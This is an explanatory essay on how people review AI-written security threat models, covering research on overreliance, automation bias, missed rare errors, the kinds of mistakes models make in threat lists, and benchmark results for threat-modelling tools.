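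They also measured a *discrimination gap*, which compares how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. The measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer in 75 to 78% of pairs, while the participants' estimates were higher in only 59 to 60%. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the reader.

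A second experiment varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third kind consisted only of a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made people more confident but didn't help them to spot errors. The right answer got the higher confidence in 54% of pairs with long explanations and 57% with the bare sentence, which is no reliable difference. Steyvers and colleagues infer that people were reading at a shallow level and taking length as a cue. (Experiments on richer kinds of explanation, including a model's displayed reasoning, come later.)

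Participants lowered their estimates when they read "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure." This suggests a remedy: make the wording match the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses from the second experiment in which the two happened to match, and both gaps narrowed. The result is promising, but it doesn't prove that the remedy works, because no one in the experiment used a model that matched its wording to its confidence throughout.

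Even then, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Across those experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it. People who rated their knowledge of a subject highly were no better at judging the model's answers on that subject.

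The clinic's developers have one advantage over those participants. If the entry had said "I am not sure whether your queries are parameterised", they could have checked the code to find out. Matching the model's wording to its confidence would not help with the password-reset codes, since a model can't hedge a threat that it never mentions. Steyvers and colleagues also leave open whether their results apply to longer answers to open-ended questions, such as a threat model.

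### Reliance in four languages

*Overreliance* means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Rathi and colleagues tested model wording in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They also studied readers in every language except Mandarin, in which the models produced too few expressions of doubt for a comparison. For each of French, German and Japanese, they recruited 45 people who also spoke English. Participants saw 60 hard geography questions, half in each of their two languages, with only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's…". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves.

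People relied on strongly worded openings about 65% of the time on average. To estimate the risk, Rathi and colleagues multiplied this rate by the share of a model's strongly worded answers that were wrong.

| Language | Reliance on strong wording | GPT-4o: strong answers that were wrong | GPT-4o: estimated overreliance | Smaller Llama 3.1: estimated overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% | 25% |
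| French | 55% | 16% | 9% | 34% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% | 48% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% | 55% |

The last two columns are calculations, because participants saw no answers and so could not have relied on wrong ones. Multiplying the reliance rate by the error rate is accurate only if people would rely on strong wording equally often whether the rest of the reply was right or wrong. That may hold for a question about the capital of Kiribati, but readers might notice a wrong answer about their own website. The two rates were also measured on different questions, geography trivia for reliance and MMLU for errors.

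The comparison between languages is more reliable because the same people answered in both. Readers relied more on Japanese replies than on English ones, whether the wording was weak, moderate or strong, even though models hedged more in Japanese. Hedging is so common in Japanese that it may carry less information. Training a model to add "I think" more often could therefore have different effects in the two languages.

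People also tend to rely even more on plain statements, such as "The answer is…", than on strongly worded ones, so removing every "definitely" from the clinic's threat list would not make its readers more sceptical.

### Can feedback correct the mistake?

The experiments on human advisers give some reason for optimism. People lost trust in a confident witness after one exposed error, and they went by accuracy when Sah and colleagues told them how each adviser had done. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* reports that a lot of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback also reduces people's overconfidence in their own judgement, but that feedback in real life is more often "spotty, delayed, and biased".

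Feedback was also unusually informative in the weight-guessing task. Each adviser was always right or always wrong, so after a photograph or two, a participant knew whether to trust the rest of the advice. The clinic's list mixes 30 real threats with 10 bogus ones. If the developers discover that the SQL injection entry is bogus, they learn that the chatbot can be confidently wrong, but not which other entries are wrong. They might even overreact and throw away the 30 real threats, much as people in the car accident experiment turned against the confident witness over a mistake that had nothing to do with the accident.

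Checking the list for bogus threats also tells the developers little about which threats it omits. If they check ten entries and find all ten correct, they have good reason to trust the other entries more. They may also come to trust that the list is complete, which they haven't tested.

A missed threat may stay invisible for years. Suppose the chance that someone exploits the reset codes is 5% a year. The chance of ten years without an attack is then 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. If a developer initially thought there was a 50% chance that the list had missed such a threat, ten years without an attack should lower that estimate only to about 37%. This assumes that the clinic would notice an attack, but an intruder who logs in with a valid reset code looks much like a patient who has forgotten a password. Even if a patient complained, someone would have to trace the problem back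 to a threat list written years earlier, possibly by a different model.

As police officers gain experience, they become more confident that they can detect lies. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* gives them as an example of people who rarely get clear feedback. A reviewer who has approved 20 threat models and heard of no attacks could easily become more confident in the same way, even if several of the models had missed something serious.

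## Why is model output tedious to check, and what does tedium do to the checking?

Someone has to compare a threat model with the system to find its mistakes, because a missed threat may never become apparent on its own. A chatbot can write "SQL injection, severity: high" in about a second, but a developer has to open the code to check it. For the next entry she may need to check the login settings, and for the one after that, the contract with the message provider. When every entry sounds equally confident, she can't tell from the list which ones most need checking.

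Suppose the chatbot lists 44 threats for the clinic and 8 of them are bogus. Suppose also that the reviewer knows the system well enough to check an entry in 6 minutes, far less than the hour that the developers spent on SQL injection. Checking all 44 takes her 264 minutes, or 4.4 hours. If she has one hour, she can check 10. If she picks them at random, the number of bogus entries she should expect to meet is

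$$10 \times \frac{8}{44} \approx 1.8$$

About six bogus entries stay in the document. She also has roughly a 10% chance of coming across none and concluding that the list is clean.

### What Shostack saw in his classes

Shostack reports on the Shostack + Friends Blog that one of his students gave ChatGPT the same prompt three times and got 20 threats on one run and 44 on another. At 6 minutes an entry, the 24 extra threats would add 2.4 hours of checking, though the student produced them with no extra effort. Either the longer list was padded, the shorter one had gaps, or both, but the student could not tell which without checking.

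The students who got 50 pages or more would need at least 100 minutes just to read them, assuming 500 words a page and 250 words a minute. Shostack saw that no one wanted to review the output. Some students learned to ask for a bullet list or tell the chatbot to be concise, which also got rid of many "imaginary risk tables". Shorter output takes less time to read, but each remaining claim takes as long to check as before.

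In *LLM Threat Modeling Is Fun*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack also observes that the students enjoyed themselves and that "no one wanted to stop producing and start evaluating". A chatbot encourages its user and suggests next steps, so asking another question is always easier than stepping back to judge the answers so far. Shostack thinks this feels productive whether or not it is, and says that people often spend far longer adjusting a prompt than the job itself would have taken. He doesn't object to the fun, since he uses games to teach security, but he suspects that some of it comes from manipulative design.

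These are a teacher's impressions of his own course. He doesn't say how many students avoided reviewing, and he had no comparison group reading 50 pages written by a colleague, which people would probably have put off too. A colleague who has written 50 pages doesn't offer to write 50 more, so the reluctance to stop producing is more particular to chatbots.

### When do people bother to check?

Someone who skips a dull check may be lazy, or may be using their time reasonably. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose between accepting an AI's answer and engaging with the task, either by verifying the answer or by doing the task themselves. They weigh, not always consciously, the time and effort of engaging against the gain in accuracy. On this account, people overrely when checking takes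 a lot of effort or when being right matters little to them.

Researchers had expected people to catch more of an AI's mistakes if it explained its answers, but experiment after experiment found no improvement. The account was meant to explain why. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task, so they saved no work.

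Five studies with 731 people recruited online tested this using mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named one of them, correctly 80% of the time. In some conditions it also showed its route, either as a line drawn on the maze or as written directions ("left, up, right, up…"). When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall.

| Change | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
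| Medium maze (25 × 25) instead of easy (10 × 10), with no route shown | Rose |
| Line added to an easy or medium maze | No clear change |
| Line added to a hard maze (50 × 50) | Fell |
| Written directions instead of a line, medium or hard maze | Rose |
| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent, hard maze | Fell |

Written directions were no better than no explanation. In a small follow-up, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong answers. In the last study, people chose between different rates of pay for working with and without an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for the drawn line than for written directions, which suggests they valued easier checking.

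A machine-written threat model is more like the written directions than the drawn line, because the reviewer has to hold a sentence in her head and trace it through a system that is somewhere else. In one respect her task is harder than that of the people in the experiment, where every wrong route crossed a wall that anyone could find by following it. The explanation under the SQL injection entry may describe flawlessly how such attacks work, but the clinic's parameterised queries, which prevent them, are not on the page.

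Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their result may not generalize, because the task was low in stakes, some participants found it fun, and the researchers had made the explanations unrealistically good. But people who use AI at work describe a similar trade-off. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, when time was short, or after a run of good results. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

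In the second part of the same research, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes faulty in a way that passed the available checks. The programmers readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did. Many of them had run only generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and some saw evidence of the fault and misread it. The cost-benefit account doesn't explain these misses, because the programmers thought they had checked the work and had not decided that checking wasn't worth the trouble.

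*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects other shortcuts of this kind from earlier research. People take fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, and experienced developers assume that code is correct once it passes its unit tests. Reviewers might similarly assume that a threat model is correct once all six STRIDE headings have something under them. A threat model also doesn't fail visibly when it contains a bogus threat, whereas code with a bug may crash.

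### Following bad advice and missing what the advice leaves out

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's advice. It leads people to act on wrong advice, as the clinic's developers would if they spent an afternoon defending their site against SQL injection. It also leads people to miss problems the system didn't flag, such as the reset codes, because they have come to depend on its warnings.

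Experiments mostly measure the first error, since it is easy to plant a wrong suggestion and count who accepts it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) comes closer to the second. It tested a tool that helps clinicians diagnose patients and sometimes withholds its answer. Withholding answers reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but it increased false negatives, the cases in which clinicians miss a real cause of illness. Perhaps the clinicians took a withheld answer to mean that there was nothing to find. If so, a shorter and more cautious threat list might give developers fewer bogus entries to believe, but also lead them to assume that the threats it omits don't exist.

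It is less clear how common automation bias is among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Five of the nine used crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, and asked them about subjects they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The survey attributes the difference to crowdworkers having little incentive to review anything properly, as Vasconcelos and colleagues would also predict. The clinic's developers fall between the two groups, because they have a stake in the site but no training in security.

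### An experiment with 2,784 people

The largest of these experiments offers mixed support for the cost-benefit account. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the claim was correct. The researchers wrote the claims themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on the same task. The first three claims were either all correct or all wrong, and the researchers scored people only on the other seven, of which four were wrong.

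Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a claim. As the cost-benefit account predicts, they rejected fewer claims and missed more errors. But they also rejected fewer correct claims, so their accuracy didn't suffer. They scored 68%, compared with 66% for participants who only had to say that a claim was wrong, and the difference disappeared once the analysis allowed for who the participants were and how long they took. Both scores were not far above the 57% that someone would have got by rejecting all seven claims without reading them.

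A reviewer of a threat list faces a similar imbalance. She should be able to say why the SQL injection entry doesn't apply before she strikes it out, but she needs no reason to leave it in, at least until someone has to do the work it calls for.

Money made no difference here, although it had in the mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 50 cents for every correct maze, while Beck and colleagues paid 75 pence only to the most accurate tenth of participants, a prize most could expect to miss. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already doing their best and that the task was too hard for some of them. The results by type of error support this. People caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong cell. They caught 31% of the mistakes that required understanding the reporting rules, and a bonus doesn't teach reviewers those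 rules.

The first three claims had no effect on how people treated the rest. Three screens in a task lasting a few minutes are a poor stand-in for months of working with the same tool, so this seems to be weak evidence against the interviewees' accounts of relaxing after a run of success. Attitudes mattered more. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they let fewer errors through. They also rejected more correct claims, but with four of the seven claims wrong, suspicion was bound to improve accuracy overall. It would help less on a list where 8 of 44 entries were bogus.

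Beck and colleagues' experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it can't show how many of the participants' errors came from following the AI and how many they would have made on their own. Participants spent about 55 seconds on each screen, and they spent no more time on wrong claims than on right ones.

### Do people miss errors because they are rare?

Most entries on a decent threat list are real, so a reviewer may go a long time between bogus ones, and that rarity alone may make her worse at spotting them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) studied this problem in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, with baggage screening and mammograms in mind. When they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence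 effect*.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also appears in professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, and that researchers have found it hard to reduce. The effect becomes extreme when targets are very rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

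Boredom seems to be a large part of why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were present either 10% or 50% of the time, and found that people missed the rare ones mainly when their attention had drifted. This is the most direct evidence for Shostack's worry about tedium, though it comes from searching pictures.

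*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity has no consistent effect on how well people can tell a target from everything else, but after a long run of finding nothing, people want more evidence before they say they have found one. The average increase in the evidence they wanted was large, but small studies reported bigger effects than large ones, so the true figure may be lower.

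### Does this carry over to reading a threat model?

Some evidence suggests that people miss more targets when targets are rarer. In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), people did a simulated clerical job with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. This is the closest experiment to text about security, but at 1% each person saw only three attacks. The effect also appears when people make careful comparisons instead of scanning a picture. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, people missed 13% of targets when targets were common and 29% when they made up half of the cases, and forensic science trainees did no better than novices.

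The laboratory figures probably overstate how often a reviewer would miss a bogus threat, because reviewers seldom get feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that the tendency to miss rare targets is considerably stronger when people learn after every trial whether they were right, because the feedback keeps reminding them how rare the targets are. Without feedback, in tasks where people sort items into categories one at a time, the tendency can even reverse, and people start to count borderline cases as targets. Deciding whether each threat on a list is bogus is a sorting task of this kind, so a reviewer who has found nothing wrong for an hour may become fussier and strike out a real threat that is oddly worded.

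Checking text is hard whatever the error rate. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* reports that proofreaders spot spelling mistakes, which they can see within a single word, more easily than errors of meaning, which they have to piece together across several words or sentences. Beck and colleagues found the same pattern in their tables. Better models make few spelling mistakes, so their remaining errors are likely to be errors of meaning, the kind that people caught 31% of the time.

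### What happens as models improve?

Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox": as automation stops more attacks, people become more likely to miss those that remain. It would be easy to conclude that better models make for worse outcomes, but the arithmetic doesn't support that. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 entries at 6 minutes each, and misses bogus ones at the rates from the 2005 experiment:

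| | Half of entries bogus | 1 in 100 bogus |
|---|---|---|
| Bogus entries | 500 | 10 |
| Missed | 35 | 3 |
| Caught | 465 | 7 |
| Checking time per bogus entry caught | 13 minutes | 14 hours |

The better list leaves 3 bogus entries in the document instead of 35, even though the reviewer is now four times as likely to miss each one. But catching a bogus entry now takes her 14 hours, far longer than before, and saves somebody only an afternoon. By Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, she will stop checking, which would be the right decision as far as bogus threats are concerned.

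A model that writes fewer bogus entries doesn't necessarily miss fewer real threats. Checking an entry also sends someone into the code and the message provider's settings, a benefit the table leaves out. The clinic's developers might have noticed the reset codes there while checking something else.

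## What do models get wrong when they write threat models?

How a reviewer catches a mistake in a threat model depends on the kind of mistake. Sometimes she needs only the diagram, and sometimes she needs the code or a talk with the people who run the business. The clinic's list could go wrong in five ways:

| Error | At the clinic | How a reviewer could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "An attacker copies records from the backup server", when the clinic has no backup server | Compare the entry with the diagram |
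| Generic threat | SQL injection, although every query is parameterised | Read the code that builds the queries |
| Wrong category | "The message provider's staff read patients' texts", filed under tampering | Compare the entry with the STRIDE definitions |
| Unfounded severity | "A flood of requests takes the site down: critical", although patients can also book by phone | Ask the receptionist what happens when the site is down |
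| Omission | Nothing about the readable password-reset codes | Go back to the system and ask what can go wrong |

Invented facts are the easiest errors to catch, because even a developer with no security training knows whether the clinic has a backup server. Catching a generic threat takes more knowledge, since the reviewer has to know what prevents the attack before she can recognise that defence in the code.

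Putting a threat in the wrong category often does little harm, because the threat is still on the list. But teams tend to choose defences by category, so the misfiled entry about the provider's staff could lead the developers to add a digital signature, which reveals that someone has altered a message but doesn't stop people reading it. The entry also makes "tampering" look covered when it may not be.

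One entry can contain several errors. "SQL injection, severity: high" is a generic threat, and its rating is unfounded too.

### When is an entry useful?

An entry can also be correct but unhelpful. Verreydt and colleagues compared how ChatGPT and STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to work through STRIDE, described threats to a facial recognition login. The system stores each face as a feature vector, a list of numbers computed from the picture. ChatGPT listed the theft of stored vectors and advised encrypting them in a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor. STRIDE-GPT explained that exposed vectors matter because an attacker might work back from them to the person or use them to train a program that fools the login.

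Other entries fell under the heading "Mindlessly repeating common security knowledge". ChatGPT warned of attackers who try one feature vector after another, and recommended limiting the number of attempts, the usual remedy for password guessing. STRIDE-GPT listed an instruction to log every successful and failed login as a threat, although logging is a defence.

Verreydt and colleagues list three qualities of a useful description. It is *actionable* if it pinpoints the design flaw and proposes a remedy, *motivated* if it argues why the threat matters, and *instantiated* if it is specific to the system. For the clinic, a description with all three might read: "Staff at the message provider can read reset codes and log in as patients, which would expose any patient's bookings. Ask for a second proof of identity before accepting a code."

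The marks come from examples, without scores, and Verreydt and colleagues leave the question of what makes users see an output as useful to later work. An entry can also have all the marks and still be false. For example, a model could write that an attacker can type database commands into the clinic's login form, that this would expose every appointment, and that the developers should parameterise their queries. This entry names a part of the clinic's site, gives a reason and proposes a remedy, but the vulnerability it describes could be made up. A reviewer can tell from the text whether an entry mentions her system, but not whether it describes the system correctly.

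### Sorting threats that someone else found

Some researchers give a model a known threat and ask which STRIDE categories it belongs to, so the model doesn't have to find threats itself. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025), in *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, tested five models this way, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six threats to 5G mobile networks. They used prompts with and without worked examples, and with and without internet search, and compared the answers with classifications from their own earlier research.

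In one threat, an attacker impersonates the part of the network that manages phones' access and so obtains sensitive information about their users. The reference answer classifies this only as information disclosure. Every model answered spoofing under every kind of prompt, and AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy suggest that the models took the network's perspective instead of the user's. But the prompt gave only the threat's name, which contains the word "impersonation", and spoofing means impersonation. The disagreement looks more like the result of a narrow reference answer than a mistake by the models. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy caution that their classifications may not be the only valid ones.

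Their other main finding, which is more useful to a reviewer, is that nearly all the answers classified eavesdropping on a connection inside the network as information disclosure and nothing else. The reference answer adds spoofing and tampering, because an eavesdropper can use what he learns to do both. Disclosure of the clinic's reset codes also leads to spoofing. A model that stopped at disclosure might write "provider staff can read messages", and the developers might dismiss the threat because appointment reminders aren't very sensitive.

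Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, repeated the exercise with eight small open models in 52 configurations. This time the prompt described each threat as well as naming it, and they checked every answer by hand. Models with extra training on telecommunications or security texts did not consistently beat their general-purpose counterparts. Larger models usually did better, but not reliably enough for threat modelling. Some answers used categories that don't exist in STRIDE, or gave explanations that contradicted the chosen category. A reviewer would spot those errors quickly. Results from small models are also weak evidence about how the leading commercial ones perform.

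Both studies test classification only. Neither shows whether a model would have thought of the eavesdropper without a prompt that named him.

### Writing a whole threat model

In *ACSE-Eval*, Munshi, Pathak and colleagues (2025) asked six models to write complete threat models for 100 systems on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Each model received the code that sets up the system and, in some runs, code for drawing its diagram. For each system, two security engineers had written a reference threat model. The designs are less "real-world" than the paper's title suggests, because engineers produced them with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Munshi and colleagues left that model out of the test for this reason.

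Munshi and colleagues mainly measured recall against the reference threat model, separately for four sets of labels: STRIDE; the OWASP Top 10, a list of common web security risks; MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques; and CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. They also measured how many of the relevant AWS services each model identified. The table gives results in percent for models that had the diagram code but no worked examples.

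| What the model had to match | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE categories | 98 | 97 | 85 | 58 |
| OWASP Top 10 risks | 89 | 88 | 70 | 41 |
| ATT&CK techniques | 47 | 43 | 39 | 19 |
| CWE weaknesses | 38 | 38 | 26 | 17 |
| AWS services | 53 | 51 | 36 | 24 |

The scores fall sharply as the labels become more specific. STRIDE has only six categories, and a long threat list will probably have something in all of them. The score appears to work by matching labels. If so, the clinic's list could get 100% on STRIDE without mentioning the reset codes, because other entries would cover spoofing and disclosure. The bottom row shows that even the best model missed nearly half of the services it should have named, so it often identified the right kind of threat but not all the places where it arises.

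None of these scores penalises bogus threats. Munshi and colleagues also compared the wording of each threat model with the reference, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were closest in meaning to the engineers'. That measure may not help much with bogus threats either, since it could rate "the queries are parameterised" and "the queries are not parameterised" as very similar.

Giving the models extra material had mixed effects. GPT-4.1 identified 51% of the services with the diagram code, up from 45% without it, which fits Shostack's expectation that reference material would help. But Claude 3.5 Haiku's STRIDE score fell from 58% to 20% when it had both the diagram code and three worked examples. Munshi and colleagues report that small models hallucinated more when given more context.

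*THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer, more direct test of precision. It describes a tool from Amazon Web Services that reads an application's code and analyses it in stages, most of them run by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool lists threats and breaks each into an attack tree, a diagram of the steps that lead to an attacker's goal. It then matches those steps to ATT&CK techniques and proposes defences. Leo and colleagues ran the tool on seven sample applications and compared it with a single request to the same model for the whole analysis.

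There was no reference answer. Three language models with different instructions graded each item from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (excellent), where 0.5 meant acceptable and 0.75 meant good. A fourth model looked for defects and could only confirm or lower the grades.

| | Tool | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| Threat descriptions | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ATT&CK labels | 0.29 | 0.63 |
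| Defences | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |

The threat descriptions scored 0.72 for relevance to the application and 0.59 for technical accuracy. The most common defect was mentioning invented components that were not in the tool's summary of the application. The tool automatically checks that each threat refers to components in that summary, but presumably a description can pass by naming a real component and still include an invented one.

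The tool assigned ATT&CK labels with a separate program that looks for similar wording, so the 0.29 is not a fair measure of language models' ability to categorise. In one example, the program labelled "Insider holds IAM permissions", a precondition for an attack, as "Serverless Execution". When Claude chose the labels itself, in the single request, the score more than doubled.

The tool found exactly 12 threats in each of the seven applications, from a travel booking site to a car factory system. This suggests that the tool's design determined the number, not the applications. A reader could easily assume that a list of 12 is complete.

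The grades deserve some caution because the graders came from the same family of models as the tool and judged each item against the tool's own summary of the application. If the summary contained an invented fact, a threat that relied on it would look sound. An independent judge from another family gave similar but more generous grades, so the panel was probably not unusually lenient. However, Leo and colleagues acknowledge that both families could share blind spots. The published figures are the panel's grades, though human experts could correct them later.

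Leo and colleagues say the tool takes ten minutes and costs $8, while people would need days to do the same work. But at 6 minutes a step, a reviewer would need 24 hours, or three working days, to check 240 steps. The 87 steps from a single request would take about 9 hours to check. They are better on most measures but cover less of what an attacker might do.

Neither *ACSE-Eval* nor *THREATFOREST* grades severity ratings separately, so a developer who sorts the threats by severity and fixes the top ten is relying on the part of the output that these tests measure least.

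### The audit that Shostack criticised

One answer that Shostack called credible enough to convince a non-expert contains several of these errors. On the Shostack + Friends Blog, he credits it to Claude, but GPT-5.4 almost certainly wrote it, so it is not evidence about Claude. He says the example came from an article in Tom's Hardware, but the article appeared on its sister site, Tom's Guide, as *ChatGPT’s new ‘Thinking’ mode just hit a 94% reasoning score*. In it, the journalist Amanda Caswell describes giving the prompt to ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Her prompt matches Shostack's copy word for word, and both accounts include the same high-priority flaw, an unsafe way of loading stored objects.

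The answer opens with four "clear, high-priority issues": passwords and secrets written into the code, SQL injection, the unsafe loading of objects, and a page that exposes log files. It adds a fifth, a debugging mode left on in "production-style code". These findings are specific and easy to check, and for three of the five the answer names the page of the site where the flaw lies. The ratings are less specific and harder to check. For example, debugging mode is dangerous on a public website but harmless on a programmer's laptop, and the code alone may not show where it will run.

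Shostack objects to the list of "Assets at risk" in the answer's threat model. It includes the integrity of the application "through unsafe object deserialization", the flaw in loading objects, but he thinks that is almost certainly not the only way to put the system's integrity at risk. Tying the asset to one attack gives the reader no reason to look for others. The list also includes two threats of information disclosure, to the server's files and to its operational secrets. Listing these threats as assets could do real harm, because someone working through the threats might skip a list of assets.

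Shostack thinks chatbots "go off in random directions" because their training data contains a limited number of threat models. His evidence for that cause is weak, but the article offers a little support for his claim about non-experts. Caswell was most impressed that the model "predicted" unsafe code elsewhere in the program because the programmer had left a password near the top. She took this as proof of contextual reasoning, but it was a guess based on what careless programmers usually do, and reading the rest of the code would have settled it. She is only one reader, and the bugs may well have been real.

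### Does a good test score show understanding?

A model that can explain SQL injection and parameterised queries may still fail to recognise that parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is reasonable to expect a person who can explain both to make this connection, and why a model may not.

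People misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a *keystone*. Let *f*\* be the correct understanding of a concept and *F* the set of all the ways in which people understand it, rightly or wrongly. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if it is a smallest set for which

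$$f \in F \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \ \Rightarrow \ f = f^*$$

Any person who answers all the keystone questions in *S* correctly has understood the concept. This guarantee covers only the human misunderstandings in *F*. A model that misunderstands the concept in a way no person would may answer every question in *S* correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly labelled them as not rhyming.

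To find out how common this is, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they asked it to recognise examples of the concept, produce new ones and edit existing ones. The failure rates were 55% for recognising examples, 40% for producing them and 40% for editing them. The 55% is scaled so that random guessing would score 100%, and the models misjudged about 28% of the examples.

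Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a benchmark score predicts how a model will do on more questions of the same kind, but they doubt that it predicts how the model will do on other tasks. A developer assumes it does when she trusts a chatbot with her website because it passes security exams. *Position* (2025) makes a related argument about using human tests on AI. A heart monitor attached to a robot may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so the number doesn't mean what it would for a patient.

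An online reply, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the experiment had no human baseline, which is a serious gap. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and if people did so as often as the models, the failures would not be peculiar to models. Its author nevertheless guesses that people would fail less than 20 to 30% of the time, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly. The reply also halves all three failure rates, to 28%, 20% and 20%. Mancoridis and colleagues say they scaled up only the figure for recognising examples, so the halved figures for the other two tasks are probably too low.

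None of the 32 concepts came from security. The closest security counterpart is *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025), which tested five models, including GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, vulnerable code and projects from a university course. They followed Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank skills from remembering facts up to evaluating designs and creating new ones. The models did well at recalling facts and identifying known vulnerabilities, but much worse at judging architectures and designing secure systems. The paper also catalogues 51 recurring misconceptions.

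The Potemkin argument would predict this pattern, but the pattern doesn't confirm it. People also find it harder to design a secure system than to remember what SQL injection is, so a model could show the same decline simply because design is harder. To distinguish the two explanations, we would need to test whether models fail on tasks that anyone with their factual knowledge would find easy.

### How old are the tested models?

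GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest models in *ACSE-Eval*, were released in spring 2025, about a year and a half before GPT-6 Astra. The Claude model in *THREATFOREST* is about a year older than Astra, and several models in the Potemkin experiment are from 2024. Neither test of whole threat models includes a model released in 2026, so neither gives an error rate for current models. The GPT-5.4 audit is more recent, but it consists of a single answer.

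*ACaM* (2026) tested methods for a task related to threat modelling, which is working out what an AI agent can do. It scored them on a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1. On ten ordinary agents, a language model alone scored between 0.67 and 0.90. A system that combined a language model with static analysis, which examines code without running it, scored between 0.89 and 1.00 and did better on every agent.

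Better models and tools of this kind should reduce some errors more than others. A model that reads the clinic's code can see that the queries are parameterised and that there is no backup server, but the code doesn't show that patients also book by phone, or who at the message provider can read the texts. *THREATFOREST* includes a stage in which a model interviews the developers. That could fill these gaps, but only if the model asks about them and the developers know the answers.

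## How much skill does it take to judge a threat model?

Judging a threat list depends partly on knowing the system, and the people who built a system usually know it better than any outside expert. The clinic's developers, for example, know that patients can book by phone, which no model could learn from the code. They can also tell whether an entry describes their site correctly.

Then she has to judge likelihood, such as whether an employee of the message provider would bother to break into patients' accounts at a small clinic. Nobody has statistics on that, so a reviewer has to reason from what the attacker would gain and risk. If the description is "motivated", in the sense that Verreydt and colleagues use, it includes some reasoning she can disagree with, which the word "high" alone does not.

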